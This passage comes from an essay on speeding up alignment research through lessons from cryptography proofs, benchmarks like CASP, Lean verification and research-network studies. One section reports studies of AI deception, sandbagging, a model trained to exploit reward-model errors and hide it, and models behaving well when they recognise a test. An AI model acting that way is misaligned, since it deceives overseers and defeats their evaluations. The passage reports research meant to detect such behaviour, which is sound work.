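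Goldwasser and Micali, in *Probabilistic Encryption*, set a much stricter standard. A cipher is secure only if nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can learn anything at all about the message from the encrypted text. Cryptographers usually test this with an imaginary game. An attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, picked by the toss of a coin, and guesses which it is. The attacker's advantage is:

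ε = P(correct guess) − 1/2

A cipher passes if no efficient attacker can get more than a negligible advantage. The cipher in the "buy" or "sell" example fails completely because the eavesdropper is always right, so ε is 1/2.

Goldwasser and Micali also built a cipher that passes if a certain mathematical problem is hard. It encrypts one bit at a time using a number *n*, the product of two secret primes. Suppose *n* is 21, or 3 × 7. To send a 0, the sender picks at random from 1, 4 and 16, which are remainders that square numbers leave when divided by 21. To send a 1, the sender picks from 5, 17 and 20, which no square leaves. The sender can do this without knowing the factors, because the recipient publishes one number from the second group, such as 5. Multiplying it by any number from the first group and taking the remainder after division by 21 gives a number from the second. The recipient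 decrypts by dividing the number received by the secret factor 3. A remainder of 1 means the bit was 0, and a remainder of 2 means it was 1.

The number 21 is easy to factor, but when *n* has hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two groups apart without the factors. Goldwasser and Micali proved that an attacker who learned anything about the message could also tell the groups apart. Their proof replaced a vague question about a whole cipher with a much simpler one that mathematicians already knew well, though they did not prove that the simpler problem is hard.

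Their definitions of security spread far beyond theory. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet, told Communications of the ACM that the encryption in today's browsers meets them.

### How proofs of security failed

In *Another look at "provable security"*, the mathematicians Koblitz and Menezes (2007) criticized how cryptographers were using such proofs, arguing that the theorem-and-proof style often produced confusing and misleading papers. The *Journal of Cryptology* printed the critique as a position paper, and its *Editor's Note* (2007) acknowledged that some cryptographers thought it did not belong there.

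*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) later listed ten important security proofs that turned out to contain errors. Seven had appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. One error, in the proof for a widely used way of preparing messages for RSA, went unnoticed for seven years. The encryption scheme OCB2 came out in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009, but researchers didn't find practical attacks on it until 2018. Koblitz and Menezes blame pressure to publish and conference deadlines that rush authors and reviewers. Authors also tend to put proofs in appendices, which reviewers don't have to read.

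Even valid reasoning can mislead if it concerns the wrong thing. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point (*x*, *y*) on a curve, and they use these points to compute a shared secret key. Both devices then display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this method was secure. Nine years later Biham and Neumann broke the method. An attacker between the devices could change both *y* coordinates to 0, and the numbers would still match because the devices calculated them from the *x* coordinates alone. In a quarter of cases both devices ended up with a key of zero, which the attacker knew.

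Lindell had proved the security of a slightly different protocol from the one in people's phones. He had treated each point as a single object, so in his version the six digits depended on the whole point and would have exposed the attack.

The blog post *breaking provably secure systems* (2010) describes a more extreme case. A researcher wanted to prove that his operating system did not leak information, and had written a formula that he thought expressed this. The blogger showed him that the formula was true of every function, so proving it would not have ruled out leaks. The researcher, unembarrassed, said his team would have to find another formula.

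Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, replied to the first version of the critique. He argued that cryptographers need rigour more than other scientists do, because an attacker looks for exactly the situations that the designer failed to imagine, so the designer's intuition is little help. If the designer never defines harm precisely, the first sign of an omission may be the damage itself. Goldreich also explained that it is better to assume that a simple problem is hard than to assume directly that a complicated system is secure, because people can judge a short, familiar assumption much more easily.

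Koblitz and Menezes still value proofs, which they say make authors more precise and rule out whole classes of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. The failures they document are a good reason to trust individual proofs less than many cryptographers did. But these failures also support Goldreich, because precise claims make mistakes easier to locate. Koblitz and Menezes could trace the Bluetooth failure to one mismatch, which would have been impossible if Lindell had only called the method "safe".

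Alignment researchers also have to prepare for behaviour they failed to imagine, but they have not agreed on definitions as useful as Goldwasser and Micali's. Even in cryptography, Koblitz and Menezes found surprising uncertainty about the right definitions (*Another Look at Security Definitions*, 2011). Similarly, Thornley's theorems about agents that don't resist shutdown are precise, but Thorstad objects to the definition of usefulness that the later experiments relied on.

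### Hidden answers for speech and proteins

A field can sometimes get a test without a theory. In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, complained in a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" that people in the field behaved more like inventors than scientists, building impressive demonstrations that taught nobody much. When the American defence research agency DARPA began a new speech programme in the 1980s, it made teams compete on a common task. The teams trained their programs on the same recordings, and a government standards laboratory scored the programs on recordings the teams had not heard.

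The score was the word error rate:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of words the program got wrong, *D* the number it missed, *I* the number it added and *N* the number the speaker said. A program that got six words wrong, missed three and added one in a 100-word recording would score 10%. Teams met to compare results and explain their methods, so good ideas soon spread from one laboratory to the others.

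In 2016 Microsoft reported that its speech recognition system had an error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of telephone conversations, about the same as professional transcribers. But a system can do well on one set of recordings and badly on others. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' systems on interviews with Americans and found an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers, against 19% for white speakers. The benchmark's single error rate had been a good guide to progress on the speakers it included, but companies could not use it to find out which speakers their systems would fail.

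The protein-structure contest CASP, which began in 1994, uses a test that is harder to cheat. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. Entrants receive only each protein's amino-acid sequence and must predict its shape. Independent assessors then lay the predicted shape over the measured one. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre).

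For years, CASP results mainly showed slow progress. On the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score was only about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to almost 60 in 2018, and a redesigned AlphaFold reached 87 in 2020. Its median score across all proteins that year was 92.4, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. Because the answers had been secret, other scientists could accept the result within weeks. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

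CASP deserves only part of the credit for AlphaFold, which also needed DeepMind's money and expertise. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had deposited in a public database over several decades. CASP's score compares fixed shapes, so a program can do very well without explaining how a protein folds or moves. Later contests have put more weight on other problems, such as how several molecules fit together.

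CASP's organisers could rely on laboratories to find the right answers independently of the entrants. No laboratory can yet determine whether a future superintelligence would be honest, so alignment researchers can test entrants against a hidden answer only if they build that answer into the test themselves.

### Getting rival theorists to agree on an experiment

Consciousness researchers don't even agree on how to measure what they study. Two leading theories differ on which brain processes make an experience conscious. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this process. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and its supporters expect the relevant activity to be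 mainly at the back of the brain.

For years, consciousness researchers mostly ran experiments that supported the theory they already favoured. In 2022 Itay Yaron and colleagues reviewed hundreds of these experiments and found that they could predict which theory a study would support from its methods alone. The Templeton World Charity Foundation tried to change this with a $20 million programme of adversarial collaborations, in which rival theorists design a test together.

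The Cogitate Consortium, which compared these two theories, published its results in *Nature* in 2025. Leading supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions, and researchers committed to neither side ran the experiments. The consortium published its plan before analysing the data. It showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. It recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in patients awaiting epilepsy surgery, electrodes inside the skull.

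| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which regions carry information about the picture? | The back of the brain is enough | The prefrontal cortex carries it too | Both regions carried some, but the prefrontal cortex lacked certain details |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture stays on | A burst when the picture appears and another when it goes | Some activity at the back tracked the duration, and the second burst was mostly missing |
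| Which regions synchronise? | Regions at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Frontal and visual regions, briefly | The lasting synchrony at the back was missing, while frontal and visual regions showed some synchrony |

Each theory therefore failed an important prediction that its own supporters had accepted. None of the leading theorists gave up his theory, and both sides argued that the failed predictions did not refute their central ideas. This argument had some merit, because a theory's central idea can be right even if the theory is wrong about where or when a signal appears. The collaboration did not make the field friendlier either. In September 2023, after publicity about the early results, 124 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

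One experiment may not be enough to change the minds of a few famous theorists, but other researchers can now see which predictions failed, and the theorists can't easily deny making them. The same approach could be useful in alignment, where people disagree about how much they can learn from deploying today's systems. Each side could write down which failures in the next generation of models would count against its view. They would still disagree about superintelligence, but would find it harder to explain away results they hadn't expected.

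### Proofs that a computer can check

Even with precise definitions, mathematicians can miss mistakes in long proofs. With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes every definition and step in a formal language, and a small core program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Authors can mark a gap in a Lean proof with the word "sorry", which a finished proof must not contain.

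In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, challenged Lean's users to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He thought it might be his most important result, but the proof was so intricate that he was not completely sure it was correct. In a project called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, volunteers led by Johan Commelin verified the part that worried Scholze in about six months and finished the rest in July 2022. They found no serious error, but they simplified part of the proof, and Scholze said the work had helped him understand why the proof worked.

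The project took about a year and a half for a single theorem, so few mathematicians had time to check their work this way. AI systems have since made it much faster. In Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), Ken Ono of the start-up Axiom described a system that had sometimes produced a complete, machine-checked proof for an open problem in about 24 hours. In August 2026, OpenAI's post *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to old problems, or substantial progress on them. According to Quartz (2026), all ten came with Lean proofs that contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

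### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI went much further, posting 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

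Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, some to repair proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with catching the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

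About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and Infobae gave the same figure in late November. OpenAI has promised to add more and warns that some of the unformalised results may contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Until someone formalises a manuscript or reads it carefully, its result is better treated as provisional.

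Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. It also reports an early assessment by Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, who looked at 30 manuscripts in his speciality. Only seven seemed notable to him, and only one had a formal verification. Lean cannot be used to tell important theorems from dull ones.

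A Lean proof can also fail to match the paper that accompanies it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to one case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code and the written paper did not match. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says the code probably contains a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Readers of the paper may therefore be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

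The statement that Lean checks may also differ from the one people care about. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, and described this as part of another famous problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official description of the problem excludes this weak kind of existence unless the solver also proves further properties, such as a minimum mass for particles. The blogger is openly hostile to OpenAI's publicity, but he quotes the exclusion from the official description, so readers can check it. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, says that the physicists who reviewed the proof for OpenAI mainly checked that the Lean code matched the claims stated in words. If the blogger is right, they confirmed a valid proof of an easier theorem, much as Lindell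 had proved the security of an easier version of Bluetooth.

Alignment theorists could use the same tools to check their theorems quickly. They would still have to decide whether a theorem about an idealised agent applies to a real AI system, and they might have many more theorems to consider.

### Benchmarks for deception and other failures

Most alignment work has no theorem to check, so researchers have followed speech researchers in building benchmarks, each for a particular kind of misbehaviour. Deception seems difficult to score because a false answer may be an honest mistake. MASK, a benchmark from 2025, deals with this by asking each model a question twice, first neutrally, to learn what the model believes, and then under pressure to say something else. If the second answer contradicts the first, MASK counts it as a lie, whether or not the first answer was true.

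Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, assembled benchmarks for deception and nine other failures, including flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They built the tests for AI agents that try out training methods, but human researchers could use them as well. Each failure has three to five benchmarks that the agents try to improve, plus a hidden one that the agents never see. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

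share closed = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combine the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores 30% instead of 50%. If a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, its combined score is zero.

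These precautions were needed, because when agents trained a model against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. With several benchmarks, the best methods also did better on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and in almost all of the longer conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour. This is good evidence that the methods changed the models' behaviour and not just their test scores, but it covers only failures that people have already recognised and learned to score, mostly in models far smaller than those in commercial use.

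### When a safety score follows general ability

Scores on a benchmark can improve while the property it is meant to measure stays the same. Suppose a test of honesty gives a point for every true answer. An older model knows the answer to 50% of the questions and a newer one knows 90%. Each model lies on one in five of the questions it knows the answer to, and gets the questions it doesn't know wrong. The older model scores 40% and the newer one 72%, although they are equally dishonest.

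*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks with their general knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores rose closely in line with both. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. The paper recommended that safety researchers focus on goals they can measure separately from general ability.

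When a benchmark's scores correlate strongly with capability, a higher score is weak evidence for any particular safety technique, since the next model might have scored higher without it. The benchmark may still be useful, because more capable models may really be safer in some ways, for instance because they understand instructions better.

The study covers benchmarks and models from 2024, and later tests have tried to avoid the problem. An overlapping group of researchers created MASK and found that larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest. Chen and colleagues compare the same model before and after training, and they disqualify any method that clearly damages its general ability. This check would not reject a method that raised a safety score by making the model more capable, although a model is unlikely to become much more capable in about 30 minutes of training.

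A score that does not correlate with ability can still mislead if the model can tell it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI research agent that saves a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py". The model taking the test might see the name and behave well because of it. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

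### Planting a flaw for auditors to find

Researchers can avoid some of these doubts by creating a model whose flaw they know and asking other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They wanted a language model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, even where the scores were mistaken. They trained it on invented documents about the errors reward models make. One supposed error was giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, so the model would add chocolate where it didn't belong. They then trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

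Four teams that knew nothing about the objective had three days to investigate. The three that could inspect the model's internal workings and training data all worked out the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal for auditing, but since only one team lacked this access, the difference could also reflect skill or luck.

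The invented documents may have made the task easier, since teams could search the training data and find descriptions of the errors the model was exploiting. If a flaw arose by accident, the training data might not describe it. The game also used a single, flawed model, so it could not measure how often the auditors would have reported a flaw in a model without one.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, only some of which it had trained to perform worse than they could. The auditors could not reliably tell which ones. Training on a correct example restored the hidden ability of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the others too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

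One game had four teams and the other had five models, which is too few to calculate a useful detection rate. CASP gives its entrants dozens of proteins in each round and has run for three decades. A similar contest for auditors would need many models, with and without planted flaws, made by people who don't build the auditing methods. The flaws would also need to be planted in several different ways, because auditors might otherwise just learn to recognise the organisers' method.

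## How researchers share ideas and work together

A good test for hidden flaws speeds up alignment research only if other researchers hear about it and use it. Faster communication may help, since scientists seem to do worse when they lose touch with the best work in their field. But if researchers all hear the same news, they may all draw the same wrong conclusion, and in a hard-to-test field they may not discover the mistake for years.

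### When a well-connected group gives up too early

The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), studied this risk with a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal had devised. He gives the example of four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works and wonder whether a new one is better. Each tests the new treatment only if they think it is probably better. Those who stay with the old one learn nothing about the new one.

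Suppose researchers A, B, C and D put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only C and D test it. It really is better, but both happen to get slightly discouraging results, which have a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

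odds after a result = odds before it × 0.4/0.6

D's odds start at 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94. If she hears both results, she multiplies her odds by two-thirds twice and ends at 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. The other three are even more doubtful, so nobody tests the new treatment again and the group never discovers its mistake. Two discouraging results in a row happen 16% of the time.

If D had not heard about C's result, she would have multiplied only once and ended at about 0.56. She would then have run another experiment, with a 60% chance of an encouraging result that would have put her back at 0.66.

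Zollman simulated larger groups thousands of times, with researchers either arranged in a ring, where each saw only two neighbours' results, or fully connected, where everyone saw all the results. The rings settled on the better treatment more often, but took longer. In later runs with ten researchers, a ring succeeded about 97% of the time and a fully connected group about 89%. A run of bad luck in a ring discourages only a few people, and the rest keep testing.

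### How hard the question has to be

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with other numbers and found that isolation helps only when the question is very hard. Zollman had assumed that the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Each researcher who chose the new treatment gave it to 1,000 patients per round. With a difference this small, about 46% of those batches contain more failures than successes, so misleading results are almost as common as accurate ones.

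If the new treatment works 52.5% of the time, only about 5% of batches are misleading in this way. Rosenstock and colleagues found that at that rate, a ring of ten did no better than a fully connected group and was still slower. Isolation also helped less in larger groups. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring got the right answer in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12% of runs. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

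Isolation therefore helps most when a few researchers are comparing similar options with little data. Some alignment research, such as agent foundations, fits that description. McAleese counted the equivalent of only eight full-time researchers in that field, and they have few results that could show whether one approach is better than another. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real research communities resemble the model closely enough for the effect to occur.

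The model also leaves out biased evidence, which may be the worst problem in alignment. Its experiments are noisy but unbiased, so anyone who keeps testing will eventually learn the truth. But if alignment researchers all use the same misleading proxy, further tests will repeat the error. Keeping them apart would help only if some of them chose a different proxy.

There are also better ways than hiding results to keep researchers from abandoning an idea. Researchers in the model drop the new treatment because they always do whatever currently looks best. In a related model by Rosenstock and colleagues, people sometimes try the option they think is worse, and the fully connected group can then do better than the ring. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups searched more widely when members copied a solution that was better than their own but not always the best one available.

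*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reviews this research and concludes that trying a variety of approaches helps with hard problems but not easy ones. In several laboratory experiments, groups solved difficult search problems better when each member saw less of what the others were doing. Zollman also warns that limiting contact delays agreement and can split a community into hostile camps. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2023) also points out that the same measures can stop scientists from quickly agreeing on a good theory.

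For alignment, this suggests sharing results widely while paying a few people to continue with approaches that others have given up on. That would keep the speed of a connected group and some of the ring's protection against bad luck. However, some of those people will spend years on approaches that really are hopeless.

### Sharing conclusions without the evidence

People can also mislead each other by sharing only their conclusions. In an example from Zollman's review, people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it contains more red or more blue. The fourth person draws two blue and one red, but everyone before has said "red". The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles, so the first and fourth draws together contain at least as many red as blue. The other two announcements slightly favor red, so the fourth person says "red" too. Everyone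 after that does the same, even if most of the marbles in the bag are blue.

Laboratory groups largely behave as this model predicts, although individuals do not reason exactly as it assumes. Groups would do much better if people announced which marbles they had drawn. An alignment researcher who hears that three respected colleagues consider an approach hopeless is in much the same position as the fourth person, unless they explain why.

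### What scientists lost in the First World War

When war broke out in 1914, scientists in Germany and Austria-Hungary lost contact with those in Britain, France and, later, the United States. Foreign journals arrived late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies, which kept the two sides apart for years.

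In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used this break as a natural experiment. They compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other side with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. American biochemists, for example, depended more on foreign research than American biologists did. If access to new research matters, the biochemists' work should have suffered more.

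Iaria and colleagues estimate that the biochemists' output of papers in top journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on foreign research also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new scientific terms. The losses were largest for the most productive scientists, and were at least twice as large for those who had depended on the most-cited 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3% or 5%.

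The war disrupted science in many other ways, so Iaria and colleagues checked alternative explanations. The result held when they compared scientists on the same side and when they left out chemists, many of whom were developing weapons. Scientists who relied on foreign research were no more likely to have died. Hostility also did not explain why people stopped citing recent work by the enemy, because citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way. Scientists had probably not seen the newer work.

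The 30% is a difference between groups and doesn't measure the loss to science as a whole. If biochemists sent journals fewer good papers, editors may have filled some of that space with other people's work. A similar limit on space may help explain why total output barely changed when Soviet mathematicians arrived in America.

Separation also made the two sides' research more different, judging by the titles of their papers. This kind of variety is useful in Zollman's model, yet the scientists who lost access produced less. That doesn't refute the model, because Iaria and colleagues measured how much scientists published and how novel it was, not how often they settled on the right theory. The war also broke most contact between the two sides, whereas in a ring, news can still reach everyone. But the results are a good reason not to restrict access to the best recent work to gain variety.

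### Ninety minutes in the same room

Researchers who can read each other's papers may still fail to find the right person to work with. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at Harvard Medical School (*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, 2017). The school was offering 15 grants of $50,000 for new uses of medical imaging, and anyone who wanted to lead a project had to attend one of three evening events.

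The 402 attendees were randomly assigned to rooms of about 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes, they took turns standing beside a poster of their idea and walking around to see the others'. Everyone later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so they differed mainly in whom they had met.

Two people from the same room had a 0.28% chance of applying for a grant together, compared with 0.16% for two people who came on the same night but sat in different rooms. This 75% increase is based on very few cases. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, and about 11 would probably have done so without sharing a room. The increase was statistically significant at the 5% or the 10% level, depending on the analysis.

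Being in the same room raised the chance of a joint application from 0.35% to 0.94% for people who already worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology. It made no detectable difference for people in different areas. Reviewers gave applications from same-room pairs about the same scores as other applications. Boudreau and colleagues did not study whether the new partners later published anything, so the trial is evidence that meetings start collaborations, but not that they improve research.

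An alignment fellowship could run a similar trial cheaply, but would struggle to get a clear answer from one cohort. If organisers divided 120 fellows among four rooms and the Harvard rates applied, they would expect about three joint applications from people in the same room if sharing a room had no effect, and about five if it had the effect seen at Harvard. Fellows may work together more often than Harvard doctors do, which would make an effect easier to detect, but organisers would probably still need to combine several cohorts.

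### Laboratories that had to move

Longer contact seems to have a larger effect. From 1997, asbestos removal at the Jussieu campus in Paris forced laboratories to move in five large waves over 17 years. They often had little notice or say in where they went, so many ended up beside neighbours they had not chosen.

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) found that laboratories that became neighbours were 3.5 times as likely to work together. Neighbours who had worked together did not collaborate significantly less after moving apart. The economist Matt Clancy takes this to mean that people need to be near each other to start working together but not to continue.

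Neighbours' joint papers were 1.36 times as likely to be among the most-cited quarter. Neighbours also produced more weak papers, perhaps because working with a team next door takes less effort, so people start projects they would otherwise have passed over. Collaboration increased most between laboratories that had been unlikely to meet in other ways, such as at conferences. In the Harvard trial, by contrast, people benefited only if they were in the same clinical area. Ninety minutes may be too short for people from different specialities to discover a shared problem.

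Neighbouring laboratories also became more alike in their topics and the papers they cited, while separated laboratories drifted apart. One would expect some convergence when people learn from each other, but it could also make a group of research teams lose its variety without anyone intending it.

People can get some of the benefits of proximity by travelling. Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018) quotes a study of chemists by Catalini, Christian Fons-Rosen and Patrick Gaulé. When travel became cheaper, distant chemists started more high-quality and novel projects together. Good scientists with weak colleagues nearby benefited most, which suggests that travel money could help an alignment researcher far from Berkeley or London a lot.

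Remote work may be a poorer way to collaborate than working in person. *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) analysed about 20 million papers and 4 million patents from the past half-century and found that teams spread across several cities were less likely to produce disruptive work, meaning work that later researchers cite without also citing the earlier papers it built on. Members of remote teams tended to share technical tasks, such as analysing data, and were less likely to think up the research together.

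If distance had the same effect in alignment, it would harm conceptual progress most. But this study is weaker evidence than the Paris one, because the remote teams chose to be remote and may have formed to carry out already well-defined projects. The measure of disruption also depends on citation habits, which differ between fields and change over time.

### Solving a problem in public

Participants in the Polymath project did much of their thinking remotely and in public. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a hard problem together by posting every idea, however incomplete. He proposed looking for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns a version of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. Roughly, a player who fills a fixed share of the squares, however small, must complete a line if the board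 has enough dimensions.

Over about five weeks, 27 people posted some 800 comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. A much smaller group, including Gowers and another Fields medallist, Terence Tao, did most of the mathematics, so the project was more like an unusually open research team than a crowd. Still, anyone could follow the argument, point out a mistake or suggest a missing step, and contributors could see which ideas others had already tried. Entrants in ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge couldn't see one another's work, and many of the winners had much the same idea.

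Later Polymath projects had mixed results. One of the best began in 2013, after Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. Participants reduced this number to 4,680, and then, using a new method from James Maynard, to 246. The work suited a group because it had separate parts that specialists could improve, and everyone could see the number fall.

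A Polymath project on the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about patterns in sequences of +1 and −1, stalled in 2010. Tao solved the problem alone five years later. He used a simplification from the Polymath discussion, but he also needed recent work by two other mathematicians that did not exist when the project stalled. Several other projects lost momentum before reaching their goals. Contributors have little career reason to persist, because the papers appear under a collective pseudonym and employers can't easily tell who did what.

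Mathematicians can usually agree within hours or days on whether a proposed step works, which keeps such a discussion moving. In alignment, the format seems best suited to problems with a theorem to prove or a number to improve. On less precise questions, participants might only raise objections that nobody can settle.

### Open posting and shared offices

Alignment researchers already post papers, half-finished ideas and criticism on the Alignment Forum, a website that anyone can read, without waiting for a journal. This probably saves months and makes it easier for newcomers to find out what has failed. Authors usually give their reasons, so readers are also less likely to copy a conclusion blindly than the people drawing marbles were.

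The site is harder to post on for people without an established record there. Resolution's founders list their names alphabetically, but they put Irving first on their launch post because an account without such a record would have faced a long screening. Screening saves readers time, but it delays the outsiders who are most likely to have unfamiliar ideas. Prominent people may also have too much influence on any such site. According to Zollman, two experiments found that a group's final estimates leaned towards the first guesses of its best-connected members.

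Shared offices, such as Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, put people from several organisations in one building. The evidence from Paris suggests this will lead to more joint projects, especially between groups that would not otherwise meet, but will also make their research more alike. The Paris laboratories kept working together after they separated, so an office manager could encourage more joint projects by seating people from different specialities together for several months and then moving them.

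### Resolution's case for a single organisation

Resolution plans to put several theory groups under one management. Its founders argue that science moves fastest when talented people with different knowledge work in the same building and talk regularly. If separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have about six chances to respond to each other.

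They expect their approaches to fill gaps in one another. One approach is debate, a proposed method of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a weaker judge can find the truth. Game theorists might prove that arguing honestly is the best strategy in a debate, but the proof would be of little use if ordinary training never led the systems to that strategy. Researchers who study how neural networks learn could help find out whether it would.

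The founders also hope that learning theory will show when during training developers can best influence a model, and that work on oversight will show what behaviour to aim for. They say working together at AISI and Timaeus persuaded them to join forces, but they give no example of a result from that work, so these combinations remain plausible plans.

The studies of contact between researchers give the plan some support. Moving near each other helped the Paris laboratories start joint work. At Harvard, brief meetings failed to connect people from different specialities, which is a reason to prefer longer contact. Resolution will have a large office in Berkeley, but some of its staff will work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. These remote staff would probably benefit from spending their first months in Berkeley, because that is when they are most likely to form new working relationships.

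Zollman's model shows how frequent exchange could lead researchers to abandon a good approach. Suppose two of Resolution's groups get disappointing early results from related approaches. If all the research directors hear within a week, they may all move their staff to something more promising, leaving no one working on an approach that was good. Separate organisations that heard the news months later might have tried it again. Resolution would have only a handful of directors and few decisive experiments, which is close to the conditions in which Rosenstock and colleagues still found that frequent exchange did harm.

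The founders recognise a version of this danger, which they call a "pull to uniformity". They plan to give research directors autonomy, which is a sensible response to the danger in the model, because directors who hear everything can still choose to continue with an unpopular approach. But directors need to keep that autonomy even after bad news. Resolution could protect it by guaranteeing each director's budget for several years, much as HHMI does for its scientists. The founders have described the culture they intend to build, but they haven't described such a guarantee.

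Independent teams outside Resolution would provide further protection, because they could learn from its results without having to follow its decisions. Resolution says it will publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether a result could help someone do harm, and it hopes to share some of its research software. This protection works only if Resolution's own hiring leaves enough independent teams.

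Outsiders could check for lost variety as Catalini did, by tracking how similar the groups' topics and references become. If the groups converged but produced few results that combined their methods, Resolution would be losing variety through close contact without getting much of the benefit.

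## Shared software, models and AI assistants

Resolution's plan to share its research software would spare other teams from writing the same code. Alignment researchers already share a lot of software, and many use AI assistants to write code. These tools clearly speed up some steps of a project, but there is much less evidence that they produce useful results sooner.

### One experiment with and without shared tools

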